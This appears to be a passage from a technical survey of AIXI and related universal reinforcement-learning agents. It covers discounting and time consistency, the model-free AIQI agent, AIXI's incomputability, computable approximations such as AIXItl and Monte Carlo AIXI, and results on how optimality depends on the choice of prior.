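Letting *m* go to infinity would avoid the need to choose a finite value, but it can leave the agent with no reward. Hutter (2003) imagines a job in which √*l* days of work in a row earn *l* days of paid holiday, with no pay for the working days. An agent with 110 days to live does best by working for 10 days and then taking 100 off. An agent with a longer life should work longer before its holiday. In the limit of infinite *m*, the agent puts off the holiday forever and earns nothing.

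Maximising the average reward per step over an infinite life does not help, because the rewards from any finite period do not affect that average. An agent could waste its first billion steps without lowering its score.

An agent with a moving horizon counts only the next few rewards at every step, as chess programs do when they search to a fixed depth. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give an example where this fails. The agent may claim a prize once, and the prize grows the longer it waits: 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead plans to wait one step and then claim 2/3. At the next step it sees that it could get 3/4 by waiting one more step, so it waits again, and it never claims the prize. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious trouble of this kind seems rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few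 strategic games reward waiting in this way.

The agent fails because it keeps changing its plan. Lattimore and Hutter call a way of weighting rewards time-consistent if the plan that looks best now will still look best later, in every environment. Let *d*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>*k*</sup> be the weight that the agent at step *k* gives to a reward at step *t*. They prove that the weighting is time-consistent exactly when each step *k* has a number α<sub>*k*</sub> such that

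$$d^{\,k}_t=\alpha_k\,d^{\,1}_t\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

In words, as the agent grows older, all the future weights may scale up or down together, but the ratio between any two of them must stay the same. A fixed lifetime meets this condition because every reward up to step *m* keeps its weight of 1. The two-step moving horizon fails it because the reward at step 3 has no weight at step 1 but full weight at step 2.

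People are often time-inconsistent too. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they prefer $100 immediately to $110 a day later. Economists model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's weight falls steeply over the first few steps of delay and more gently after that. If the weight depends only on the delay, only geometric discounting is time-consistent. It multiplies the weight by a fixed number γ below 1 for each step of delay. One can read 1 − γ as the agent's chance of dying at each step.

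Geometric discounting also brings back a horizon. Hutter defines the effective horizon as the number of steps after which at most half of the total weight remains. For γ = 0.95, that is about 14 steps. He remarks that an effective horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but clearly too short for chess, and that for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. In the original two-button world, the agent tries R only if γ is above 1/2, because at lower values future rewards count for too little to make the trial worthwhile.

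Hutter also considers weights that depend on the date of the reward rather than on the delay. With a weight of 1/(*t*(*t*+1)) for the reward at step *t*, the effective horizon at step *k* is *k* steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages and still keeps to its plans. Hutter finds this appealing because a person of age *k* seldom plans for more than the next *k* years. In the prize game, the options lead to quite different lives:

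| Weighting | Behaviour in the prize game | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime *m* | Waits until the last step and claims *m*/(*m*+1) | Yes |
| Moving horizon of 2 steps | Never claims the prize | No |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | Claims 3/4 at step 3 | Yes |
| 1/(*t*(*t*+1)) | Claims 1/2 at step 1 | Yes |

If the agent in the last row first met the same game at step 100, it would wait six steps and claim 7/8.

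In 2003 Hutter favoured weighting step *t* by 2<sup>−*K*(*t*)</sup>, where *K*(*t*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *t*. This makes the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function. He was unsure whether the choice of horizon would be central to the theory of planning, or would matter little as long as the horizon was very large and simple to describe, such as 2<sup>65536</sup> steps. In the prize game, an agent with that lifetime would wait 2<sup>65536</sup> − 1 steps for a prize barely larger than the one it could have had at step 100, which suggests that the choice can matter even when the horizon is very large.

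Small inconsistencies are fairly harmless. Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on the resulting loss that shrinks with the changes in the weights, so rounding errors in a geometric discount cannot cause an agent large losses. They also use game theory to work out what an agent should do if it knows that its weights will change, since it may gain by giving up some reward to bind its future self to the present plan. *Decoupling Time and Risk (2026)* studies the problem in agents trained to play Atari video games. It compares time-consistent and time-inconsistent agents, including an inconsistent one that also receives the time step as an input, so that this input alone cannot explain the difference. The paper concludes that accounting for how the best policy changes over time is critical when the discount is not geometric, though the comparison with the time-aware agent rests on only three runs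 per game.

A short horizon also makes an agent reckless. An agent that counts only the next reward sees an action as perfect if it yields a reward of 1 now, even if every later reward is 0. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls such an agent "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". In practice, designers often have to accept a short horizon because a deep search takes too much computation. The agent in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* searches as far ahead as its computing resources allow. Its planner can recommend exploration only if the benefits arrive within the search horizon, so the agent also uses a separate rule to take occasional exploratory actions.

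### AIQI: returns without a model or a plan

AIXI predicts percepts and then searches through possible futures. Much of practical reinforcement learning does neither. Model-free methods learn directly from experience how much reward tends to follow an action, and for years nobody had shown that such a method could be optimal in environments as general as AIXI's. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, present an agent of this type, AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction. (A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action and then following a given policy.)

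AIQI applies Bayesian prediction to its own returns. The return at a step is the discounted sum of the next *H* rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and rounded down to one of *M* levels. A return-predictor takes a history and an action and gives a probability for each level. AIQI keeps a weighted mixture ψ of many return-predictors and updates their weights by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does with environments. Its estimate for an action is the average

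$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_{z} z\;\psi(z\mid h\,a)$$

over the possible levels *z*. On most steps AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability τ it picks an action at random instead.

The agent cannot know the return for a step until it has seen the next *H* rewards, which complicates updating. Kim and Lee therefore insert returns into the history only every *N*th step, with *N* at least as large as *H*, and use *N* separate mixtures that take turns. By the time a mixture has to predict again, all the earlier returns it needs are complete.

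Their main theorem is that for any tolerance ε above zero, one can set the parameters so that AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value, with probability one, in every environment of the class. For a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem's conditions allow at most one random action per thousand steps on average and require at least 1,000 levels and returns that cover 66 steps. They also prove that AIQI ends up within ε of AIXI when one measures both by AIXI's beliefs.

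The proof depends on the random actions, because a Bayesian mixture may stay wrong about actions the agent never takes. AIQI takes every action with at least some minimum probability at every step, so it cannot stay badly wrong about short deviations from its usual behaviour. Kim and Lee show that the loss from never planning is then at most a sum of small one-step errors plus a remainder that discounting makes negligible. The same technique works for Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that plans only one step ahead, if it also takes random actions.

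The proof assumes that the discount falls off geometrically or faster. Its most demanding assumption is a "grain of truth", which means that the mixture must include the true probabilities of AIQI's own returns. Those returns depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on the mixture, so the condition refers to itself. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. AIXI does not need this assumption in an ordinary computable environment, because it predicts only the environment, not itself.

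The theorem's notion of optimality is also weak, because it compares AIQI only with the best policy from the situation AIQI has already reached. In the two-button world with the trap, AIQI presses R at some point. If A is true, it earns nothing from then on, but no other agent in its position could earn anything either, so AIQI still counts as optimal.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI lacks one of AIXI's strengths when learning from someone else's behaviour. In a simplified version of their example, a safe opening move always earns 0.2 at the end of a round. A bolder opening earns 1 if the player then makes every move correctly and 0 otherwise. The agent learns from the record of a player who usually made a mistake after the bold opening and averaged only 0.1 with it. AIQI learns those averages and chooses the safe opening, without taking into account that it could play the rest of the round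 better than that player did. AIXI values an opening by assuming that it will act as well as it can afterwards, and Hutter proved in 2002 that it learns to act optimally from such a record whenever any policy can.

Kim and Lee also tested a computable version of AIQI against the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI on a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, a simplified form of poker and a small grid world, with eight runs each. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time in all three. Much of this advantage comes from skipping the search, which let AIQI complete 100,000 steps while the AIXI approximation completed 10,000. Kim and Lee note that the approximation can reach optimal play in these games given orders of magnitude more computing power.

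## What it would take to run AIXI

Kim and Lee compared AIQI with a heavily reduced version of AIXI, because no computer, however fast, can run the original. AIXI's equation depends on facts about programs that no general procedure can establish in a finite time, and *From AGI to ASI* calls this "the big crux".

### Programs that never answer

A computer would have to run each program on the past actions to eliminate those that do not fit the history. Some would print the first thousand percepts correctly and then keep computing without printing more. Such a program may be slow or stuck in a loop, and Turing's halting result means that no general test can distinguish the two cases. The computer cannot safely ignore the program, because if it is short, it carries a lot of weight.

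A computer can build up the sum in stages. At stage *k*, it runs every program of up to *k* bits for *k* steps and adds the weights of those that have reproduced the history by then. These totals approximate ξ from below. A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall from stage to stage.

*On the Computability of AIXI*, by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, proves that AIXI is incomputable on every reference machine. Suppose that some program did compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then use it to build a hostile environment, which works out what AIXI will do next and pays 0 for as long as the agent does exactly that. Once the agent does anything else, it pays 1 at every step from then on. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight *w* in the mixture. As AIXI follows its own policy it receives only zeros, and since it learns to predict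 the results of its own behaviour, the reward it expects falls towards 0. But the hostile environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its share of the mixture is still at least *w*, and on a scale from 0 to 1 any other action is worth at least *w*. Sooner or later AIXI would have to switch, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions. (The real AIXI escapes the contradiction because no program can simulate it, which also leaves it outside its own environment class.)

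### Ties and degrees of incomputability

Choosing an action adds another difficulty, which is detecting ties. If one action is worth 0.6 and another 0.5, good enough estimates will eventually separate them. If both are worth exactly the same, the estimates may swap places forever, and no estimate along the way can establish that the values are equal. Any rule would do for breaking a tie once it was known.

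Logicians sort incomputable problems into levels, which they call the arithmetical hierarchy. At level 1 are the computable problems, where a program gives the answer and stops. Level 2 contains the limit-computable ones. For these, a program can produce one guess after another and eventually settle on the right answer, but nothing signals that it has settled. At level 3, even a machine that could consult a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that answers every question about halting, might only be able to settle in this way. Leike and Hutter prove that the agents below need at most these levels:

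| Agent | Exactly the best policy | A policy within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, discounting, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI, discounting, recursive definition | 3 | 2 |

The first row assumes that the environment's probabilities add up to one and that the discount is computable. Tolerating a small loss ε lowers the level by one in every row, because the agent only has to estimate each action's value to within ε/2 and choose the action with the highest estimate, without ever needing to detect a tie. The allowed loss can shrink over time at any computable rate.

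The two definitions with discounting differ in how they treat futures in which the percepts stop. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 followed by zeros forever. The original definition counts rewards only along futures that never end, so an agent using it chooses the second action. The recursive definition counts each reward as it arrives, so an agent using it chooses the first. The recursive definition is also easier to approximate, because the calculation doesn't have to establish whether a future goes on forever.

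Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable. For the original definition with discounting, they prove this for particular reference machines, where even an almost optimal policy can fail to be limit computable. For the recursive definition, their bounds leave open whether exact AIXI is limit computable, but an almost optimal version is limit computable on every reference machine.

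They regard limit computability as the least one should ask of an ideal agent, because an ideal that nobody can approach would be useless for guiding practical research. It is still a weak property, because an agent running the limiting procedure would always have some action available, but there would be no way to tell whether another hour of computing would change it.

If AIXI's lifetime is fixed at *m* steps, only finitely many policies differ within that time, so the best one is a finite table, and a program containing that table exists. AIXI with a given lifetime is computable in that sense, although no general method can find the right table. Leike and Hutter therefore ask for a single procedure that works for every *m*.

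### AIXItl: the best program that can prove its worth

Hutter designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, named after its time limit *t* and length limit *l*. He rejects the obvious approach of leaving long and slow programs out of the mixture and then searching the whole tree of futures. He considers the result practically useless because in chess it would outplay only other brute-force searchers with a similar time limit, and those are poor players.

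AIXI*tl* instead searches through programs that choose actions. Each program must output an action and an estimate of its future reward. Without a check, a program could be selected by always outputting the maximum estimate. Hutter therefore admits a program only if there is a proof that its estimate never exceeds its true expected reward under ξ, whatever the history. That expected reward is incomputable, but a computer can approximate it from below, so a program can avoid overestimating by running the approximation for a fixed time and outputting the value reached.

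The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Write out every string of a fixed length *l*<sub>P</sub> and keep those that prove, in a chosen system of logic, that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard every program longer than *l* bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history for at most *t* steps of computation. If it has not answered by then, set its claim to zero.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.
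5. Receive the next percept, add it to the history and go back to the third instruction.

There are about 2<sup>*l*</sup> programs of up to *l* bits, and each may run for *t* steps, so choosing one action takes time of order *t*·2<sup>*l*</sup>. If *l* is 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text) and *t* is a million steps, a machine that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would need roughly 40 billion years to choose one action. Checking the proofs at the start takes a further *l*<sub>P</sub>²·2<sup>*l*<sub>P</sub></sup> steps, usually a far larger number because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. AIXI*tl*'s own code is short, and its length grows only with the logarithm of the three limits.

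Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. This means that, after every history, its claim is at least as high as the other program's. However, it uses about 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as much computation as each program it is compared with. The ranking also compares provable claims, not rewards. A trained neural network might play superb chess, but AIXI*tl* ignores it if it cannot back its moves with claims that someone can prove. Hutter doubts that good decisions are ever made without any justification, but he concedes that the justification may not translate into a useful bound on reward. He also points out that AIXI*tl* may switch programs at any step, so one program may have to continue a plan that another started.

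*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) removes the limit on program length and replaces the time limit with programming languages in which every program always finishes. It aims to study the theoretical limits of computable agents. *The New AI* instead suggests replacing Solomonoff's prior with the Speed Prior, which also penalises slow programs and which a computer can approximate to any chosen accuracy.

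### The Monte Carlo approximation

In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Joel Veness and four colleagues, including Hutter, presented the first version of AIXI that ran on an ordinary workstation. They replaced both halves of AIXI with methods that need less computation.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" represents the agent's beliefs with context-tree weighting, a prediction method developed for compressing data. The method treats the history as a string of bits and replaces the set of all programs with a set of trees. Each tree uses the last few bits to forecast the next one. For example, a tree might look only at the last bit if that bit is 1, but at the last two bits if it is 0. That makes three cases, and for each one the tree counts how many zeros and ones have come next. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the probability it gives to another one is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so one zero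 and three ones give 0.7.

Trees have code lengths, as programs do. The code for the tree with three cases is 10100, with a 1 for each branching and a 0 for each end, so its weight is 1/32. Small trees start with more weight, much as short programs do in AIXI. Adding up all the trees that look back at most *D* bits, one by one, would take about 2 to the power 2<sup>*D*</sup> operations. Context-tree weighting gets the same sum in about *D* operations. For each possible run of recent bits *n*, it stores

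$$P_n=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}(n)+\tfrac12\,P_{0n}\,P_{1n}$$

The first term comes from trees that stop at *n* and predict from its count. The second comes from trees that extend one bit further back, with separate branches for a 0 or a 1 before *n*. A new bit changes only the *D* or so entries that match the recent history. Actions become part of the history but do not change the counts, so the trees predict percepts given actions.

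For planning, a full expectimax search was out of the question. In tic-tac-toe, 9 actions, 19,683 observations and a horizon of 9 steps give at least 10<sup>47</sup> branches. Veness and colleagues adapted Monte Carlo tree search, which had already worked well in programs for the board game Go. It samples possible futures and stores the average reward that followed each action. In a situation *h* that it has met before in the search, it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

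$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

The first term is the average reward after *a* in the samples so far, scaled by the remaining horizon *m* and the range of possible rewards from α to β. The second is large for actions the search has rarely tried. *T* counts visits and *C* sets the balance between the two terms. The trees supply a random percept after each action and update on it as if it were real. When a sample reaches a new situation, the search adds that situation to the stored tree and picks random actions up to the horizon. It then records the total reward and undoes the updates. As the number of samples grows, the averages converge to the expectimax values for the beliefs in use.

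### Scores and computing budgets

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small tasks. In the tiger task, the agent can open one of two doors, with gold behind one and a tiger behind the other, or pay a small price to listen, which gives the correct answer 85 per cent of the time. In the extended version it must sit to listen and stand to open a door. The opponent in tic-tac-toe moves at random, and the one in rock-paper-scissors always repeats rock after winning with it. Eight of the tasks have a known best score, and the agent came close to it with these resources:

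| Task | Steps of experience | Samples per action | Seconds per action | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
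| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Each task uses a different reward scale; in the poker game, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The machine had two quad-core processors and 24 gigabytes of memory. The agent matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task where Veness and colleagues could compare them.

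The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only the walls next to it, food and ghosts in a direct line, and whether food is near. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its trees used the last 96 bits, and each step of this game takes 26 bits, so its forecasts used less than four steps of history.

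The scores are better evidence of the agent's learning than of its planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a planner that tries each first action and then moves at random, the results hardly changed on most tasks. The large exception was the extended tiger task, where the average fell from 3.97 to −0.97. They also chose the length of memory and the search horizon separately for each task, so the agent relied on some outside knowledge. They thought it unrealistic to expect this version to handle real images or sound.

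Work over the next few years extended the method to larger classes of models. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) replaced the most recent bits with logical statements about the whole history, as Veness and colleagues had already proposed. This lets the agent use a fact from long ago without remembering everything since. Its designers can also build in background knowledge, but the agent selects its features at the start and doesn't change them afterwards. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) lets the agent receive new knowledge while it runs.

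Another approach, Self-AIXI, changes how the agent plans. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* describes it as an alternative to expectimax. The agent uses a weighted mixture of policies to predict its own later actions, then takes the action that looks best if those predictions hold. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people arguably plan this way too, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. Some researchers also regard language models as rough versions of AIXI's predictor. The 2022 system was the richest direct approximation of the whole agent that its designers knew of, but they still called a good practical approximation an open problem.

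### What unlimited computing would leave unsolved

In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter writes that AIXI reduces the conceptual problems of artificial intelligence to purely computational ones. If he is right, AIXI separates the problems that more computing power would solve from those that would remain difficult even with unlimited computing power.

The "unlimited computing" needed to solve chess is a very long but finite search, while AIXI needs a computation that never ends, because even its almost optimal version exists only as a limit. AIXI therefore does not turn driving a car into a problem like chess. Someone would also have to supply a reward that represents good driving.

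AIXI's theory separates the experience an agent needs from the calculation it needs. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, which can be read by anyone who knows the two prime factors of a public number. The decoding rule is short, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it. Finding the factors may take an ordinary computer longer than anyone could wait, but the theory counts only steps of interaction, not the time spent calculating. Hutter calls this separation one of the key insights behind the theory.

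A limited agent can be uncertain both about its environment and about the results of calculations it has not finished. For example, it may know the public number exactly and still have to guess its factors. AIXI's probabilities concern only which environment it is in. Material published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes attempts to assign probabilities to logical statements, including statements about what a program will do, and adds that AIXI does not apply when an agent must reason about its own reasoning in this way. Hutter's claim therefore goes too far, because how to reason well about unfinished calculations is a conceptual problem that AIXI avoids by assuming every calculation is finished.

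Some critics consider coping with limited resources the central problem of intelligence. The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (Thórisson, 2020) discusses this definition. AIXI lacks knowledge but not resources, so it meets only half of Wang's condition. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) accept much of his definition but would give slightly more weight to success at tasks. By that standard AIXI has a better claim to be intelligent, although nobody can build it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) assumes that the world is larger than any agent in it, which is the opposite of AIXI's assumption.

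*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) considers a related objection, that an incomputable method cannot be a foundation for artificial intelligence because nobody can build a system that uses it. It also gives the usual reply, which goes back to Solomonoff, that algorithms can approximate the ideal and be judged against it as a "gold standard". Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to the minimax principle, which defines perfect play in chess and has guided programs that cannot compute it. Defenders can add that we are unlikely to know what an agent should do with limited computing power if we cannot say what it should do with unlimited computing power.

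The reply justifies having a definition, but it does not show that the best limited agent resembles a scaled-down AIXI. Veness and colleagues took from AIXI the plan of combining a weighted mixture with a search through possible futures. The methods that made this practical came from data compression and computer Go, where people had long worked with limited time and memory. AIQI's lead over the Monte Carlo agent in Kim and Lee's experiments supports Wang's position, because limited computing changed which design did better. But Kim and Lee kept the weighted mixture and dropped only the search.

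## What AIXI is guaranteed to achieve, and how far that depends on its prior

AIXI can serve as a gold standard only if the exact agent, with all the computation it needs, would do well. Hutter argued that it would, showing how ordinary problems fit into the model and giving theorems about optimality. Later work, some of it his own, found that these theorems establish much less than they seem to, because AIXI's behaviour can depend heavily on its prior.

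### Familiar problems as reward problems

Hutter's 2005 book covers four kinds of problem that usually have separate theories: predicting sequences, playing games, minimising functions and learning from examples. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, he first writes each problem in its usual form, with the probabilities known. He then translates it into actions, percepts and rewards and shows that the two versions are equivalent. Finally, he replaces the known probabilities with the universal mixture and asks in what sense AIXI solves the problem.

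In sequence prediction, the action is a guess at the next symbol, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. In a game, the reward comes at the end and the opponent is part of the environment, so AIXI has to learn from play how good the opponent is. To minimise a function, the agent picks a point, observes the function's value there and gets a higher reward for a lower value. If only the last value counts, it can spend all its earlier steps searching. In learning from examples, the percepts contain pairs, such as a photograph and its label, and sometimes a photograph whose label the agent must supply. The pairs carry most of the information, and the agent needs the rewards mainly to learn what to do with them.

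This shows that one agent can attempt all four problems, but not how well it solves them. Even in sequence prediction, AIXI does not simply reduce to Solomonoff's predictor. It has to learn from its rewards that correct guesses earn them, and its mixture gives probabilities for percepts but not for its own guesses. Hutter proved an error bound for AIXI in a very restricted setting, but he calls the bound too weak to be of practical importance.

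Hutter's doctoral student Shane Legg was more confident. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) shows how the many classes of environment relate to one another and identifies those in which universal agents learn to behave optimally. Legg took the variety of these classes as support for the claim that AIXI is superintelligent.

### A score that AIXI maximises by construction

If AIXI really is optimally intelligent, Legg reasoned, one can turn the theory around and use it to measure intelligence. He and Hutter had collected definitions from many fields and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version gives each policy π a score, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

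$$\Upsilon(\pi):=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here *V*<sub>ν</sub><sup>π</sup> is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy scores well if it earns high reward in many environments, and the simple ones count most.

The score is the expected reward of π under the universal mixture, so it expresses Hutter's original ranking of agents numerically. AIXI again ranks highest by definition, so its score is not independent evidence that it is intelligent.

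No agent scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains one environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives a reward of 0. An agent that minimises its expected reward gets the lowest score. Scoring that low is just as hard as scoring high, since replacing each reward *r* with 1 − *r* turns a minimiser into a maximiser.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by Leike and Hutter, also points out that a computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum by memorising AIXI's first moves. With a geometric discount of γ = 0.95, the rewards after step 90 carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight. A program with a table of AIXI's responses to every history of up to 90 steps could then repeat a single action forever and still score within 0.01 of AIXI.

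### Three meanings of "optimal"

Being best on average, as the score measures it, is only one of the things people have meant by calling AIXI optimal:

| Notion | What it requires | Does AIXI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Best on average | The highest expected reward under a given prior | Yes, under its own prior |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one | Yes, but so does every policy |
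| Asymptotic optimality | Expected future reward approaches the best possible in the true environment | No |

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Legg listed this among the strongest known results for a completely general agent. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Even a policy of always doing nothing is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Suppose another policy did. Then there must be a history after which the idle policy does nothing and the other policy acts. Consider an environment that reproduces the percepts of this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing at that moment and 0 forever if it does anything else. The idle policy does better in this environment, which contradicts the assumption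 that the other policy does at least as well in all of them.

The same construction works for any other policy, even an incomputable one, because the environment's program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. It also doesn't require an exotic environment, since this one has only finitely many states.

### A third program and the dogmatic prior

In the two-button world, L gives a reward of 1/2 under both program A and program B, and with three steps left AIXI presses R to find out which program is true. We now add program C, under which L gives 1/2 until the agent presses R, and every step from then on gives 0. We write *c* for C's share of the total weight, and A and B split the rest two to one, as before.

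Pressing L three times still earns 3/2. Trying R is worth 5/3 if C is false and nothing if C is true, which makes its value

$$(1-c)\times\tfrac53+c\times 0$$

This is less than 3/2 whenever *c* is above 1/10. AIXI then presses L, and since all three programs give the same result for L, C keeps its share.

C's share depends on the length of its code. On the toy machine, the codes that begin with 11 are still free, and the choice among them makes a large difference:

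| Code for C | Share of C | When AIXI tries R |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 1/13 | With 3 or more steps left |
| 110 | 1/7 | With 5 or more steps left |
| 11 | 1/4 | Never |

These three machines run the same programs, and only one program's length differs between them, by at most two bits. This difference would barely affect a passive forecaster, because data would soon correct its forecasts, but it can determine whether AIXI ever discovers the better button.

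Leike and Hutter build a trap like C around any computable policy π. Start with a universal mixture ξ and a small number ε. Define an environment ν that gives percepts with the same probabilities as ξ while the agent does what π would do, but pays 0 forever once the agent departs from π. Then mix the two:

$$\xi':=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The new mixture still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it is a legitimate universal prior and corresponds to some reference machine.

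While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so their shares stay at 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε) respectively. If the agent departs from π, ν gives no reward and ξ gives at most 1, so the expected reward for departing is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The expected reward for following π is the same as it would be under ξ alone. AIXI follows π as long as that reward is more than ε.

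With ε = 0.01, AIXI is about 99 per cent certain that deviating from π leads to zero reward forever, and it can deviate only if the expected reward from π falls to 0.01 or less. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because the fear of hell makes the agent follow an arbitrary policy. In a prediction task, that policy might get only every third bit right. AIXI would still follow it and earn an average reward of 1/3, less than the 1/2 expected from random guessing.

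The intelligence measure depends on the machine in the same way. If one machine defines the score and another supplies AIXI's prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For every computable policy, there is also a machine that gives it a score close to the maximum. The measure is general and formal, but it is not objective, because changing the machine can reverse the ranking. Hutter had described it in 2009 as "extremely general, objective, fundamental, and formal".

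Another machine causes a different failure, making an AIXI with two actions and a lifetime of *m* steps indifferent between all policies. Every program on this machine begins with *m* extra bits, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. Under the prior, each extra bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the actions that reach the environment are random whatever the agent chooses.

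*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's doctoral thesis, describes a machine that disables AIXI*tl*, the computable version of AIXI that runs a program only if there is a proof that the program never overestimates how well it will perform. Before running a program, this machine searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, and it would spoil the program's output if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never finds a contradiction, but by Gödel's theorem arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. No program can therefore be given the required proof, so AIXI*tl* has nothing to run.

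### Why AIXI stops exploring under any prior

A better prior would not make AIXI asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau proved this for every agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the proof.

Suppose L gives a reward of 1/2, while R starts a long run of zero rewards and then returns the agent to where it began. The runs get longer with time, so pressing R at step *t* has an expected value of at most 1/*t*. If AIXI explored forever, it would learn to predict the results of its own policy and would come to expect almost no reward each time it pressed R. But the weight of the true environment never falls below its initial value *w*, and pressing L forever has value 1/2 there, so AIXI always expects at least *w*/2 from its best option. These two expectations eventually contradict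 each other, so AIXI must at some point stop pressing R for good.

In a different environment, identical up to that point, R gives a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. AIXI never discovers this, and its expected reward stays 1/2 below the best possible from then on. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". AIXI makes no mistake by its own beliefs, because it expects another trial of R to lose more reward than it gains.

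This seems to contradict Legg, who wrote that Hutter had proved convergence to optimal behaviour in any setting where a general agent can achieve it. Hutter's theorem, however, applies only to a class of environments if suitable policies eventually do as well as possible in every environment in the class. The class of all computable environments does not meet this condition. The theorem does apply to an agent whose mixture contains only ergodic environments with finitely many states, if the agent's horizon keeps growing. Leike calls the theorem "a source of great confusion" because its original statement did not make clear which policy produces the history.

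In 2011 Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is asymptotically optimal in the strict sense, which requires the shortfall from the best possible value to shrink to zero along the agent's actual history. The agent must keep exploring forever, because the environment may change after it stops. Each exploration must last for the agent's entire effective horizon, because the payoff may come at the end, and the shortfall may be large in the meantime.

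A weaker standard requires only that the shortfall, averaged over all steps so far, shrink to zero. Deterministic policies can meet it only if their effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. This excludes the weighting of 1/(*t*(*t*+1)) that Hutter found appealing. Its horizon equals the agent's age, so each exploration takes up a fixed fraction of the agent's life so far. For suitable horizons, Lattimore's BayesExp meets this standard by adding bursts of exploration to AIXI whenever it expects to learn enough from them.

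### Thompson sampling and its price

Another repair is Thompson sampling, in which the agent plans for one environment at a time instead of the whole mixture. It picks an environment at random, with probability equal to that environment's current share of the weight. It follows the best policy for that environment for a full effective horizon, then updates its beliefs and draws again. Lattimore and Hutter's result does not apply because the agent acts at random. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment of the class, whatever the discount.

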